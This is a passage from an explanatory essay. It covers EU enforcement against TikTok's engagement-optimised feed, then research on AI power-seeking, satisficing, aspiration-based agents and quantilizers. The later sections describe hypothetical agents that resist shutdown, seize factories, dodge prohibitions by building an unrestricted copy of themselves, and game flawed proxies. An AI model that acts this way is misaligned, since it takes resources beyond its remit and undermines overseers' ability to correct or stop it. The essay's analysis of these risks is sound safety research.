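The user's habits are the same on day 6 as on day 0. The feed escalates for five days, with each increase larger than the one before, then slows as it runs out of other subjects to replace. The system also cannot detect why the user watches for longer. Someone upset by a video may watch it to the end, just like someone who enjoys it.

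The example also suggests why a "not interested" button might help only briefly. If tapping it on day 6 halved the ratio of body image videos to others, their share would fall back to 62.7%, and one more day of the same viewing would restore it to 77.1%. The Commission makes a similar complaint about the real button, saying in a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' choice to see less of something.

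Unlike this example, TikTok's actual system has "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. They could work like the cap on notifications in the earlier toy example. A ceiling of 20% would stop the loop there, however long the user watched. But *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok has not disclosed how much repetition it allows. The Commission considers the dispersion models an inadequate safeguard.

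The loop can also run much faster than once a day. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026), written from the point of view of Amnesty International, reports that the human rights organisation found a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour.

TikTok accepts part of this account. In its 2025 risk report, which Isola analyses, it acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly viewing some permitted material may harm their well-being. It is harder to establish how often this happens. According to Martin, the Commission obtained internal documents and studied some 20,000 videos with help from mental health and design specialists. But the Commission has kept its testing methods secret, so outside researchers cannot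 repeat the work.

### Changing the objective or adding friction

Some of the Commission's demands would change what the feed is optimised for, while others would add friction, meaning anything that makes it harder to keep watching.

| Change sought | Findings | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Give more weight to users' explicit preferences | November | Objective |
| Stop using viewing time to recommend videos | November | Objective, and the data behind it |
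| Make user controls easier to find and use | November | Information from the user |
| Test the algorithm regularly | November | Oversight |
| Disable infinite scroll over time | February | Friction |
| Introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night | February | Friction |
| Stop recommending minors' videos to others | July | Which videos the feed can choose from |

Controls that are easier to find could have little effect by themselves. If the formula gives too little weight to a user's choice, more people will find the button but their feeds will hardly change.

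Viewing time can influence a feed in three ways. The system can use past viewing to infer what a person likes, and it can score each candidate video by predicted viewing time. The company can also test two versions of the whole system and keep the one that produces more viewing. The Commission's wording clearly covers inferences from past viewing and probably covers scoring by predicted viewing time, but it may not cover the company's tests. If it doesn't, TikTok's engineers could remove viewing time from the formula, test many versions without it, and keep the one that people watch longest.

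Other kinds of engagement could also sustain the loop. If TikTok allocated the feed in the example above by likes instead of viewing time, and the user was 1.5 times as likely to like a body image video as any other, the share of body image videos would still rise from 5% to about 37% in six days. The demand for explicit preferences is therefore at least as important as the ban on viewing time, but its effect depends heavily on whether a like counts as an explicit preference.

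Friction, such as a break, changes the user's behaviour but leaves the company's objective the same. In the model of impulsive scrolling by Kleinberg and colleagues, a break would lower the chance that a user impulsively continues to the next post. If that chance fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the user would see an average of one unwanted post per session instead of nine. But the company would still have reason to look for videos that are harder to resist, which could gradually undo the improvement. A user might also spend less time on the app but still see only videos about dieting.

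### TikTok's reply and what happens next

In February, TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In November, it said that the Commission's statements "are fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform’s architecture and our commitment to user safety", according to Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It added that it has a strong record of protecting users and gives them "direct and intuitive control over their content experience".

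None of the three sets of findings is final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance does not publish its revenue, but according to Stokel-Walker it reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. That would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Past fines under the DSA have been far smaller. For example, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025.

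A fine could come in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), but the procedure has no fixed deadlines. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission describes TikTok as cooperative so far and would rather fix the problem than punish the company, which makes a negotiated settlement possible. In December 2025 the Commission closed the advertising part of its investigation after TikTok made binding commitments.

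The Commission also proposed new legislation, the KIDS Act, in September 2026. The act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children, and officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" could make the rule easy to satisfy, because a platform could add users' survey answers to its formula with a weight too small to matter. A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, may require companies to let consumers switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

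### Whether friction reduces use

The best evidence on time limits comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. Some participants received an app that let them set a daily limit for each of their other apps. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Nobody paid them to use the app, yet over 12 weeks they spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on social media, YouTube and web browsers than the comparison group. This suggests that many people want help to use their phones less.

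The researchers also paid some participants to cut down for three weeks. These people used the same apps for 56 fewer minutes a day while the payments lasted, 19 fewer in the next three weeks and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. Part of the reduction outlasted the payments, as one would expect if scrolling is partly a habit.

Limits that are easy to dismiss appear to do much less. Internal TikTok documents made public through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky describe a test of a time-limit tool for teenagers, with a default limit of 60 minutes a day. Daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or just over 1%, according to *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege*, a report by Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) for the American broadcaster NPR. TikTok said the lawsuit took outdated documents out of context. The result still supports the Commission's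 view that TikTok's tools are easy to dismiss and add only "limited friction".

Evidence on autoplay is more limited. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner and colleagues asked American Netflix users to turn autoplay off and found that this reduced viewing by roughly 20 minutes a day. But the study had only 76 participants, and the end of an episode is a much clearer place to stop than the end of a 20-second video.

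A pause before an app opens may also help. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people who used an app that made them wait briefly and then asked whether they still wanted to open the app they had selected. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the apps they had chosen to restrict. By the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. This part of the research had no comparison group, and people who install such an app already want to cut down. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that giving people the option not to open the app had a larger effect than the wait.

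None of these experiments removed infinite scroll from a short-video feed, so the effect of the Commission's most visible demand is uncertain. The results suggest that TikTok could comply with a demand for breaks that users can dismiss with a tap and see almost no change in use. A regulator would probably need to specify how much a break should reduce use, or how hard it should be to skip.

### American laws and Meta's settlement

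American states have concentrated on minors. From 25 January 2027, New York's SAFE for Kids Act will prohibit platforms from showing under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. *Meta's Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, explains that an addictive feed is one that selects or ranks content using information about the user or their device. The law therefore restricts the data a feed uses but not the objective it optimises. A feed that showed every teenager in the state the same most-watched videos might still be legal, although it would be ranking by engagement.

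California has a similar law, which the technology trade group NetChoice challenged as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of it, but did block a rule on hiding like counts. The judges reasoned that some personalised feeds may express a platform's views while others may only respond to users' behaviour, so they could not reject the law for every platform at once. Platforms could still challenge it individually, and Meta, Google and TikTok each did so that November. In a separate case in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and awarded $6 million in damages, but both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American (2026).

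Meta's settlement with 48 states, announced in August 2026 and subject to court approval, requires more friction. Teenagers will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can raise, according to the privacy group EPIC. The Alabama Attorney General's Office says the apps must also impose a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. These limits are more like the binding ones in Allcott and colleagues' experiment than like TikTok's prompt. But teenagers did not choose them, and may try harder to get around them.

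Teenagers can also switch to a chronological feed, but the personalised one remains available. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) therefore note in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal could leave Meta's core recommendation business largely intact.

### Choice, displacement and verification

Many people like feeds that respond to what they watch. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may be helped by videos from others in recovery, and a new user may be unable to describe what they want to see. A feed that relies on explicit preferences takes more effort to use and could work less well for people who don't state any. These are stronger objections to breaks and the end of infinite scroll, which restrict everyone, than to the Commission's demands on ranking. If TikTok's system puts viewing time ahead of a request to see less of something, giving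 that request more weight would increase users' control.

People may also move to another app. Meta says that teenagers do this when one app restricts them, and has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta has an interest in seeing its competitors restricted, and the experimental evidence is mixed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and participants also spent less time on other social media. But in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (2025), Guy Aridor blocked Instagram on people's phones for a week or two, and they moved some of that time to other social apps. TikTok's closest rivals offer similar feeds of short videos, so more time could shift from TikTok to them.

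Meta's settlement is meant to address this. Its stricter limits, including 60 minutes a day on each platform, take effect only once Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent ones. Roughly 30% of the $17.1 billion also depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments. This resembles the cap on both notification apps in the earlier example. The DSA already covers all the largest platforms, but the Commission enforces it case by case, so TikTok might have to change its feed while rivals keep theirs. Proceedings against Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat are still under way.

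Regulators can check for friction by opening the app, but a change of objective is much harder to detect. They could create pairs of test accounts that follow the same people and like the same videos, but watch videos on one subject for different lengths of time. If the feeds in a pair diverged, viewing time would still be affecting the recommendations. This test would not require access to the code, and a Commission official told reporters that the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". But TikTok might recognise test accounts and treat them differently, which is why the Commission keeps its methods secret.

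TikTok's own evidence is of limited use so far. Isola notes that TikTok partly justified its rating of the remaining risk by counting videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so those removals are not evidence of whether dispersion works. The company also measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by what happens to their feeds afterwards.

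TikTok probably has better evidence. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition and whether they also reduced viewing time.

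Dittmer wants binding design standards that would require companies to give specific evidence that they comply. Meta's settlement provides for an independent auditor, but Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* reports that most of the auditor's recommendations will not be binding. To verify that a company had changed what its feed optimises for, an auditor would need to see which versions of the feed the company tested and which measure it used to choose between them. If the company still chose versions by viewing time, removing viewing time from the ranking formula would have changed less than it seemed.

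## Whether an agent that aims for "enough" still expands

Feeds and trading systems expand because their owners profit from viewing time or speed. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions, could expand for another reason. Some researchers argue that any sufficiently capable agent will gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. If they are right, a limit on what an agent produces might not limit how much it takes over. An agent that aims to make 100 paperclips could end up seizing factories, just like one that aims to make as many as possible.

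### Why a chess robot might resist shutdown

An early version of this argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes several "drives" that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. It wins no games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It would play better with more computing power, so it also has a reason to break into other machines, even though its designers gave it neither of these aims.

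The argument has four premises:

1. The agent takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down.
3. The agent is capable enough to recognise this and act on it.
4. Nothing in its goal counts against the harm it would do.

The agent will therefore gather resources and resist shutdown. Gathering resources would be growth, and it could become escalation if the agent used them to improve itself and then gathered more at a faster rate. Omohundro expects self-improvement too, because a better algorithm helps with every later decision.

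The fourth premise gives designers the most room to act, though it is easy to overlook. Omohundro doubts that simple prohibitions would work. He suggests that a system made averse to changing its own code might build a second system and change that one instead.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the vague phrase "almost any goal" a precise meaning. The paper models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function, *R*, represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

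Suppose an agent can either shut down or settle permanently into sorting post, playing chess or making paperclips. A reward function assigns a different number to each of these four final states. There are 24 ways to match four given numbers to the states, and shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on. So whatever the four numbers are, three quarters of the possible goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. With 99 activities instead of three, the proportion rises to 99%.

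The theorem extends this kind of counting to many other environments. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of long-run outcomes, and suppose that *A* contains a copy of *B*, meaning that relabelling the states would turn *B* into part of *A*. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, and subject to a condition about overlap with other outcomes, Turner and colleagues prove that

P(*A*) ≥<sub>most</sub> P(*B*)

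Here P(*A*) is the probability that a goal drawn from some distribution makes an outcome in *A* optimal. The subscript "most" means that, among all the versions of that distribution in which states swap rewards, at least as many favour *A* as favour *B*. In the example, *B* is shutdown and *A* is the set of three activities.

They also define an agent's power in a state *s* as the reward it could earn from there, averaged over many possible goals:

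POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the most total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. E is the average over goals, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down permanently has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With three to choose from, its power is 3/4.

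Turner and colleagues show that keeping more options open tends to increase power and to be optimal. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads to a single permanent "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those that have nothing to do with the game's score.

But gaining power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to prefer any of three towns. The north road leads to all three, but the east road is a quicker way to two of them. The north road keeps more options open, but it is the better choice only if the traveller prefers the third town, which has a probability of 1/3. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a formal example with the same probabilities. The action that leads to a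 power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, and the one that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that there are finitely many states, that the agent can always tell which one it is in, and that it acts optimally. The count also treats every reshuffling of the rewards alike, whereas engineers choose goals deliberately. In the example, an engineer who wanted the agent to shut down could choose one of the 6 goals that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that such goals may be hard to specify. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents accumulate resources.

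The theorem still applies to a bounded objective, because with finitely many states every reward function already has a maximum. For example, a goal might give 1 point to any state with at least 100 paperclips and nothing for extra ones. If shutting down would leave the agent with only 60, it has a reason to stay on. If it already has 100 and they will still be there after shutdown, it loses nothing by shutting down. So the bound helps only if shutdown leaves the goal achieved.

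### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that resources would often be useful to an agent but denies that it will therefore pursue them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. The second premise therefore doesn't establish the conclusion unless the fourth also holds, and that depends on what the agent counts as a drawback.

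Gallow then asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. In a one-off choice between two acts with different consequences, these desires are equally likely to favour either act. Over a series of choices, Gallow finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to keep more choices open for later.

The third bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can play up to nine rounds of Russian roulette and may stop before any of them. It has ten possible plans, from playing no rounds to playing all nine, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably play, because playing leads to more choices if it survives.

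Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Turner and colleagues comes from different assumptions about what a goal can include. Gallow lets the agent's desires depend on how it achieves something, so 100 paperclips from a seized factory may be worth less to it than 100 from its own. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so different actions that lead to the same state earn the same reward for it. Gallow's approach is reasonable when nothing is known about the agent's goal. But if an engineer specifies only "100 paperclips", the goal doesn't cover how the agent makes them, and the plan most likely to produce them is best by that goal. Gallow's argument is stronger against predictions about unknown agents than against the worry that an engineer will forget to include a penalty.

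*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection for agents with several goals. Power might help with each goal, but gaining it could mean sacrificing some of the others. Anyone predicting catastrophe would have to show that an agent cares so little about the other consequences that it would accept humanity's complete disempowerment. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the second premise, arguing that it needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means.

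The bias towards preserving desires matters for redesign because an agent that protects its goal would resist engineers who wanted to correct it. Gallow considers this bias the most plausible of the tendencies other researchers have proposed. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects it, roughly because an agent can't fail at a goal it no longer has.

### When power can be ranked

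Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original argument. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. Survival is usually such an option, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

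But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine equally likely.

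| Agent | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Satisfied by only one of the ten outcomes | 11% | 25% |

Neither option gives more power for every goal. This weakens the second premise, because "more resources" is not a single thing that helps every agent. An agent that aims for "enough" is closer to the first row, because it has less use for the power to reach rare outcomes and more use for the power to prevent the few outcomes that would count as failure.

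Tarsney's exception is absolute or nearly absolute power, which would appeal to most agents unless they already have very good prospects or gaining power requires giving up a lot. Suppose an agent can attempt to take complete control, and will then achieve its goal only if the attempt works. An agent with a modest goal may already have a 95% chance of success, so it should make the attempt only if it is more than 95% likely to work, whereas an agent with a 5% chance should try even if the attempt is only 10% likely to work. The modest agent is much less willing to gamble, but it still has a reason to take power when doing so is safe and requires giving up little. Tarsney thinks the argument supports relatively few predictions if future agents live in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can get near absolute control.

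### Satisficing and the second factory

An obvious remedy is to build an agent that stops looking for improvements once it has a good enough plan. According to *The choice is yours*, an introduction to the idea for general readers, the economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing", in a 1956 paper. A satisficer accepts any option that meets its standard, whereas a maximiser looks for the best one.

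Suppose an agent's goal is to make 100 paperclips. If it uses only the factory it already has, it succeeds with probability 0.95. If it also seizes a second factory, the probability rises to 0.999, so an agent that maximises its chance of reaching the target will seize it. The objective is bounded, since a 101st paperclip is worth nothing, but the agent can always try to become more certain of making the first 100. It may go on to seize a third factory or place guards at the two it has.

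The gain from the seizure is only 0.049, so the agent would leave the factory alone if it considered the seizure even a twentieth as bad as failing to make the paperclips. As Gallow's argument suggests, the result depends on whether the goal counts such actions as bad. But an engineer would have to think of every such action in advance, and satisficing is attractive partly because it seems to make this unnecessary.

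A satisficer with a standard of 0.9 accepts the ordinary plan, but it accepts the seizure as well.

| Rule | Ordinary plan (0.95) | Seizing a second factory (0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the chance of success | Rejected | Chosen |
| Accept at least 0.9 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Accept at least 0.99 | Rejected | Acceptable |

The standard alone does not determine what the agent does. If the agent considers the ordinary plan first, it will choose that plan and stop searching. If it picks at random from ten acceptable plans, nine of which involve seizing a factory, it has a 90% chance of seizing one. Lowering the standard to 0.5 would not rule out any of these plans, and raising it to 0.99 would rule out the ordinary plan.

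Satisficing still improves on maximising, because the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the seizure. People who satisfice mostly do ordinary things, probably because ordinary plans come to mind first. An AI agent might do the same if it searched in a similar order, but then its safety would come from the search order. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions, makes this reliance on ordinary behaviour explicit.

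### Delegating the work to a maximiser

A satisficer could also meet its standard by building a maximiser. This objection dates back to at least 2011, when Stuart Armstrong posted "Satisficers want to become maximisers", which is listed in *Satisficer*, GreaterWrong's index of forum posts on the subject.

Suppose the agent accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 0.9 chance of success. It could use its own factory, but scheduling deliveries, machines and repairs would take hundreds of decisions. Or it could copy its own program, remove the line that tells the copy to stop at 0.9, and let the copy do the work. This plan is shorter, so the agent may well find it first. The copy then seizes the second factory. The original agent needed only a 0.9 chance, but the result is the same as if its designers had built a maximiser.

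Making the agent lazy could make this worse. If its designers gave it a small penalty for every step of its own planning, to discourage elaborate schemes, it would have a reason to delegate. It would do very little itself and leave the work to a copy without that limit. Omohundro describes a system that gets around a prohibition in the same way, by building a second system.

Delegation may have drawbacks for the agent, though. An agent with several goals might expect a maximiser to damage some of them. Its designers could also treat whatever its copy does, including any seizure, as the agent's own action. These are good reasons to expect less delegation, but they come from the agent's other goals, which a satisficer that cares only about paperclips lacks. The objection shows only that the standard does not stop satisficers from building maximisers, not that they usually will.

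### Aiming at an average

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his collaborators have tried to design agents that do not maximise any function of the state of the world. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes how the agent instead receives a set of constraints called an aspiration. In the simplest version, set out in SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the expected value of some quantity must equal a target. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips must make 100 on average, so a plan that would average 150 is as wrong as one that would average 50.

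Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm for a more general version, which Heitzig co-wrote. An aspiration can be a range instead of a single number and can cover several quantities at once, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. For one quantity and one target, it works roughly as follows:

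1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could achieve from each state and after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action, using any criteria its designers choose.
3. If the target lies outside that action's range, the agent finds a second action that misses in the opposite direction.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back to the target.
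5. After acting, it sets a new target that suits its new situation, and repeats the process.

Suppose the target is 100 paperclips. A slow machine can make 50 to 90 on average, depending on how the agent runs it, and a fast one can make 140 to 200. The agent can use the slow machine with probability 0.8, aiming for 90, and the fast one with probability 0.2, aiming for 140. It then makes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 140 = 100 paperclips on average. This plan still involves some maximising, because when the agent picks the slow machine, it has to get as much out of it as it can.

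The fifth step keeps the average outcome on target when chance changes what the agent can achieve. Suppose a third machine can make 50 to 150 paperclips, so a target of 100 is halfway up its range. Good wire would shift the range to 80 to 180 and bad wire to 20 to 120, and each is equally likely. The agent stays halfway up whichever range it gets, so it aims for 130 with good wire and 70 with bad wire, for an average of 100.

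Because the target applies to the average, a single run can end far from it. An agent that made 200 paperclips half the time and none the other half would still average 100. A homeostatic objective would penalise both results. Dima and colleagues suggest reducing this variation by preferring low-variance actions, but the basic target does not require it.

An exact target doesn't rule out the second factory either. If the agent aims for a 0.95 chance of success, the ordinary plan meets the target exactly. Seizing the factory with probability 0.951 and otherwise doing nothing also meets it, because 0.951 × 0.999 is about 0.95. The agent has no reason to prefer this strange plan, but the target doesn't exclude it.

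A SatisfIA project member acknowledges a version of this problem in a forum comment, noting that unsafe ways to achieve a goal may be too common for a random choice among successful plans to be safe. The project therefore uses the freedom in the second step to favour safer actions. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria, including how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned and how far it departs from a default way of acting, such as one learned from people. A seizure would probably do badly on both of these criteria.

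To avoid a new kind of extreme behaviour, they recommend against always choosing the action with the lowest risk score, *g*. Instead, the agent chooses at random with probabilities proportional to e^(−*βg*), where *β* sets how strongly the scores matter. If *β* is 1 and the seizure scores 3 points worse than the ordinary plan, the agent will choose the seizure about 5% as often. That would be a large improvement on an even chance, but the agent would still choose the seizure about once in every 21 choices. Raising *β* would make seizures rarer but bring the agent closer to minimising the score.

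The algorithm comes with a proof that the agent will meet any achievable aspiration on average. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can never return to a state it has left, and that it already knows the probability of every consequence. A real factory has far too many states to list. Dima and colleagues think that an agent could learn the necessary estimates instead, and report promising early experiments with a single quantity.

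SatisfIA also assumes that designers will write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. This rules out agents built as a single large neural network, like today's language models, because their way of making decisions emerges during training.

The delegation objection also remains, because an aspiration-based agent could ask a maximiser to meet its target as reliably as possible, and the maximiser might seize the second factory to do so. SatisfIA notes that preventing this would take a further rule against causing other agents to maximise, which it describes as beyond the project's current scope.

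## Quantilizers and impact penalties

A satisficer treats a bizarre plan and an ordinary one alike if both meet its standard. Designers can instead start from behaviour they trust and limit how far an agent departs from it. Quantilization limits how much more often an agent takes any given action than a trusted person or system would. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score for changing what it can do later.

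### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a formal version of satisficing. It works in four steps:

1. The designers supply a trusted distribution, *D*, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often a person would take it.
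2. The agent ranks the actions by its objective.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the distribution.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under *D*.

Suppose that factory managers who were asked for 100 paperclips would come up with a million plans, all equally likely to be proposed, one of which is to seize a second factory. That plan has the highest chance of success, so a maximiser chooses it. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1% picks at random from the best 10,000 plans, so it seizes the factory with a probability of one in 10,000.

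The guarantee follows from the last two steps. The agent discards all but a fraction *q* of the probability and scales up what remains by 1/*q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *D*. If each action *a* causes some harm *h*(*a*), which can be zero but not negative, then

expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *h*(*a*)

where *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses *a*. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the trusted distribution. If one trusted action in a million is disastrous and *q* is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000. The designers don't need to know which action is disastrous, and the bound holds even if the objective ranks that action first.

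A smaller *q* gives a higher score but a weaker guarantee. The table assumes that scores under the trusted distribution follow a bell curve, and that one in a million actions drawn from that distribution is disastrous.

| *q* | Average score (standard deviations above the trusted average) | Maximum risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
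| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |

Each row after the first multiplies the maximum risk by ten but adds less to the score than the row before. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fairly mild optimisation.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher score. If an agent made one action a thousand times more likely, all the hidden harm might be in that action. A quantilizer spreads this risk by raising the probability of every action it keeps by the same factor.

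Quantilization partly addresses the worry that an agent will delegate its work to a maximiser. Building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely do.

### When the guarantee weakens

The guarantee is worthless if the trusted distribution is unsafe. If one trusted action in 50 is disastrous and *q* is 1%, the upper limit on the risk is 200%, which rules out nothing. Choosing at random also doesn't make an agent safe by itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the earlier theorems about power to other ways of making decisions, including a quantilizer with a starting distribution in which all outcomes are equally likely.

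A trusted distribution can also look safe because hidden benefits offset hidden harms. For example, a manager might take a cautious action half the time, with an unnoticed benefit of 1,000, and a risky action the other half, with an unnoticed harm of 1,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the objective ranks the risky action higher, a quantilizer with a *q* of 50% always takes it, causing a hidden harm of 1,000 each time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only straightforward imitation keeps a guarantee.

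Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. An agent that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The risk can grow much faster if the harm comes from a sequence of actions. Suppose ten large sell orders in a row would crash a market, and a trusted trader places a large sell order in 10% of decisions. If the decisions are independent, the chance that ten decisions in a row are all large sell orders is one in 10 billion. But if those orders make up the entire top tenth of the ranking, a quantilizer with a *q* of 10% would sell every time. Over *n* decisions, quantilizing can multiply the risk by up to (1/*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

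Designers could instead apply the quantilizer once, to a plan for the whole day. The probability of ten large sales in a row would then be at most one in a billion. But the designers would need a trusted distribution of whole days of trading, and the agent would gain less, because it would improve on ordinary behaviour once instead of at every decision.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a robot was supposed to move forwards, but the proxy was how far it leaned, so an agent that optimised the proxy leaned forwards and fell over. In a pinball game, the optimiser learned to trap the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely.

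The quantilizers outperformed the optimiser on all three tasks, but they beat an agent that imitated the human demonstrations on only one. With a *q* of 1%, the robot did substantially better than the imitator. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Small samples may partly explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

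### Choosing the best of *n* answers

Developers of language models already use something similar. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for quality. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to the same question, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

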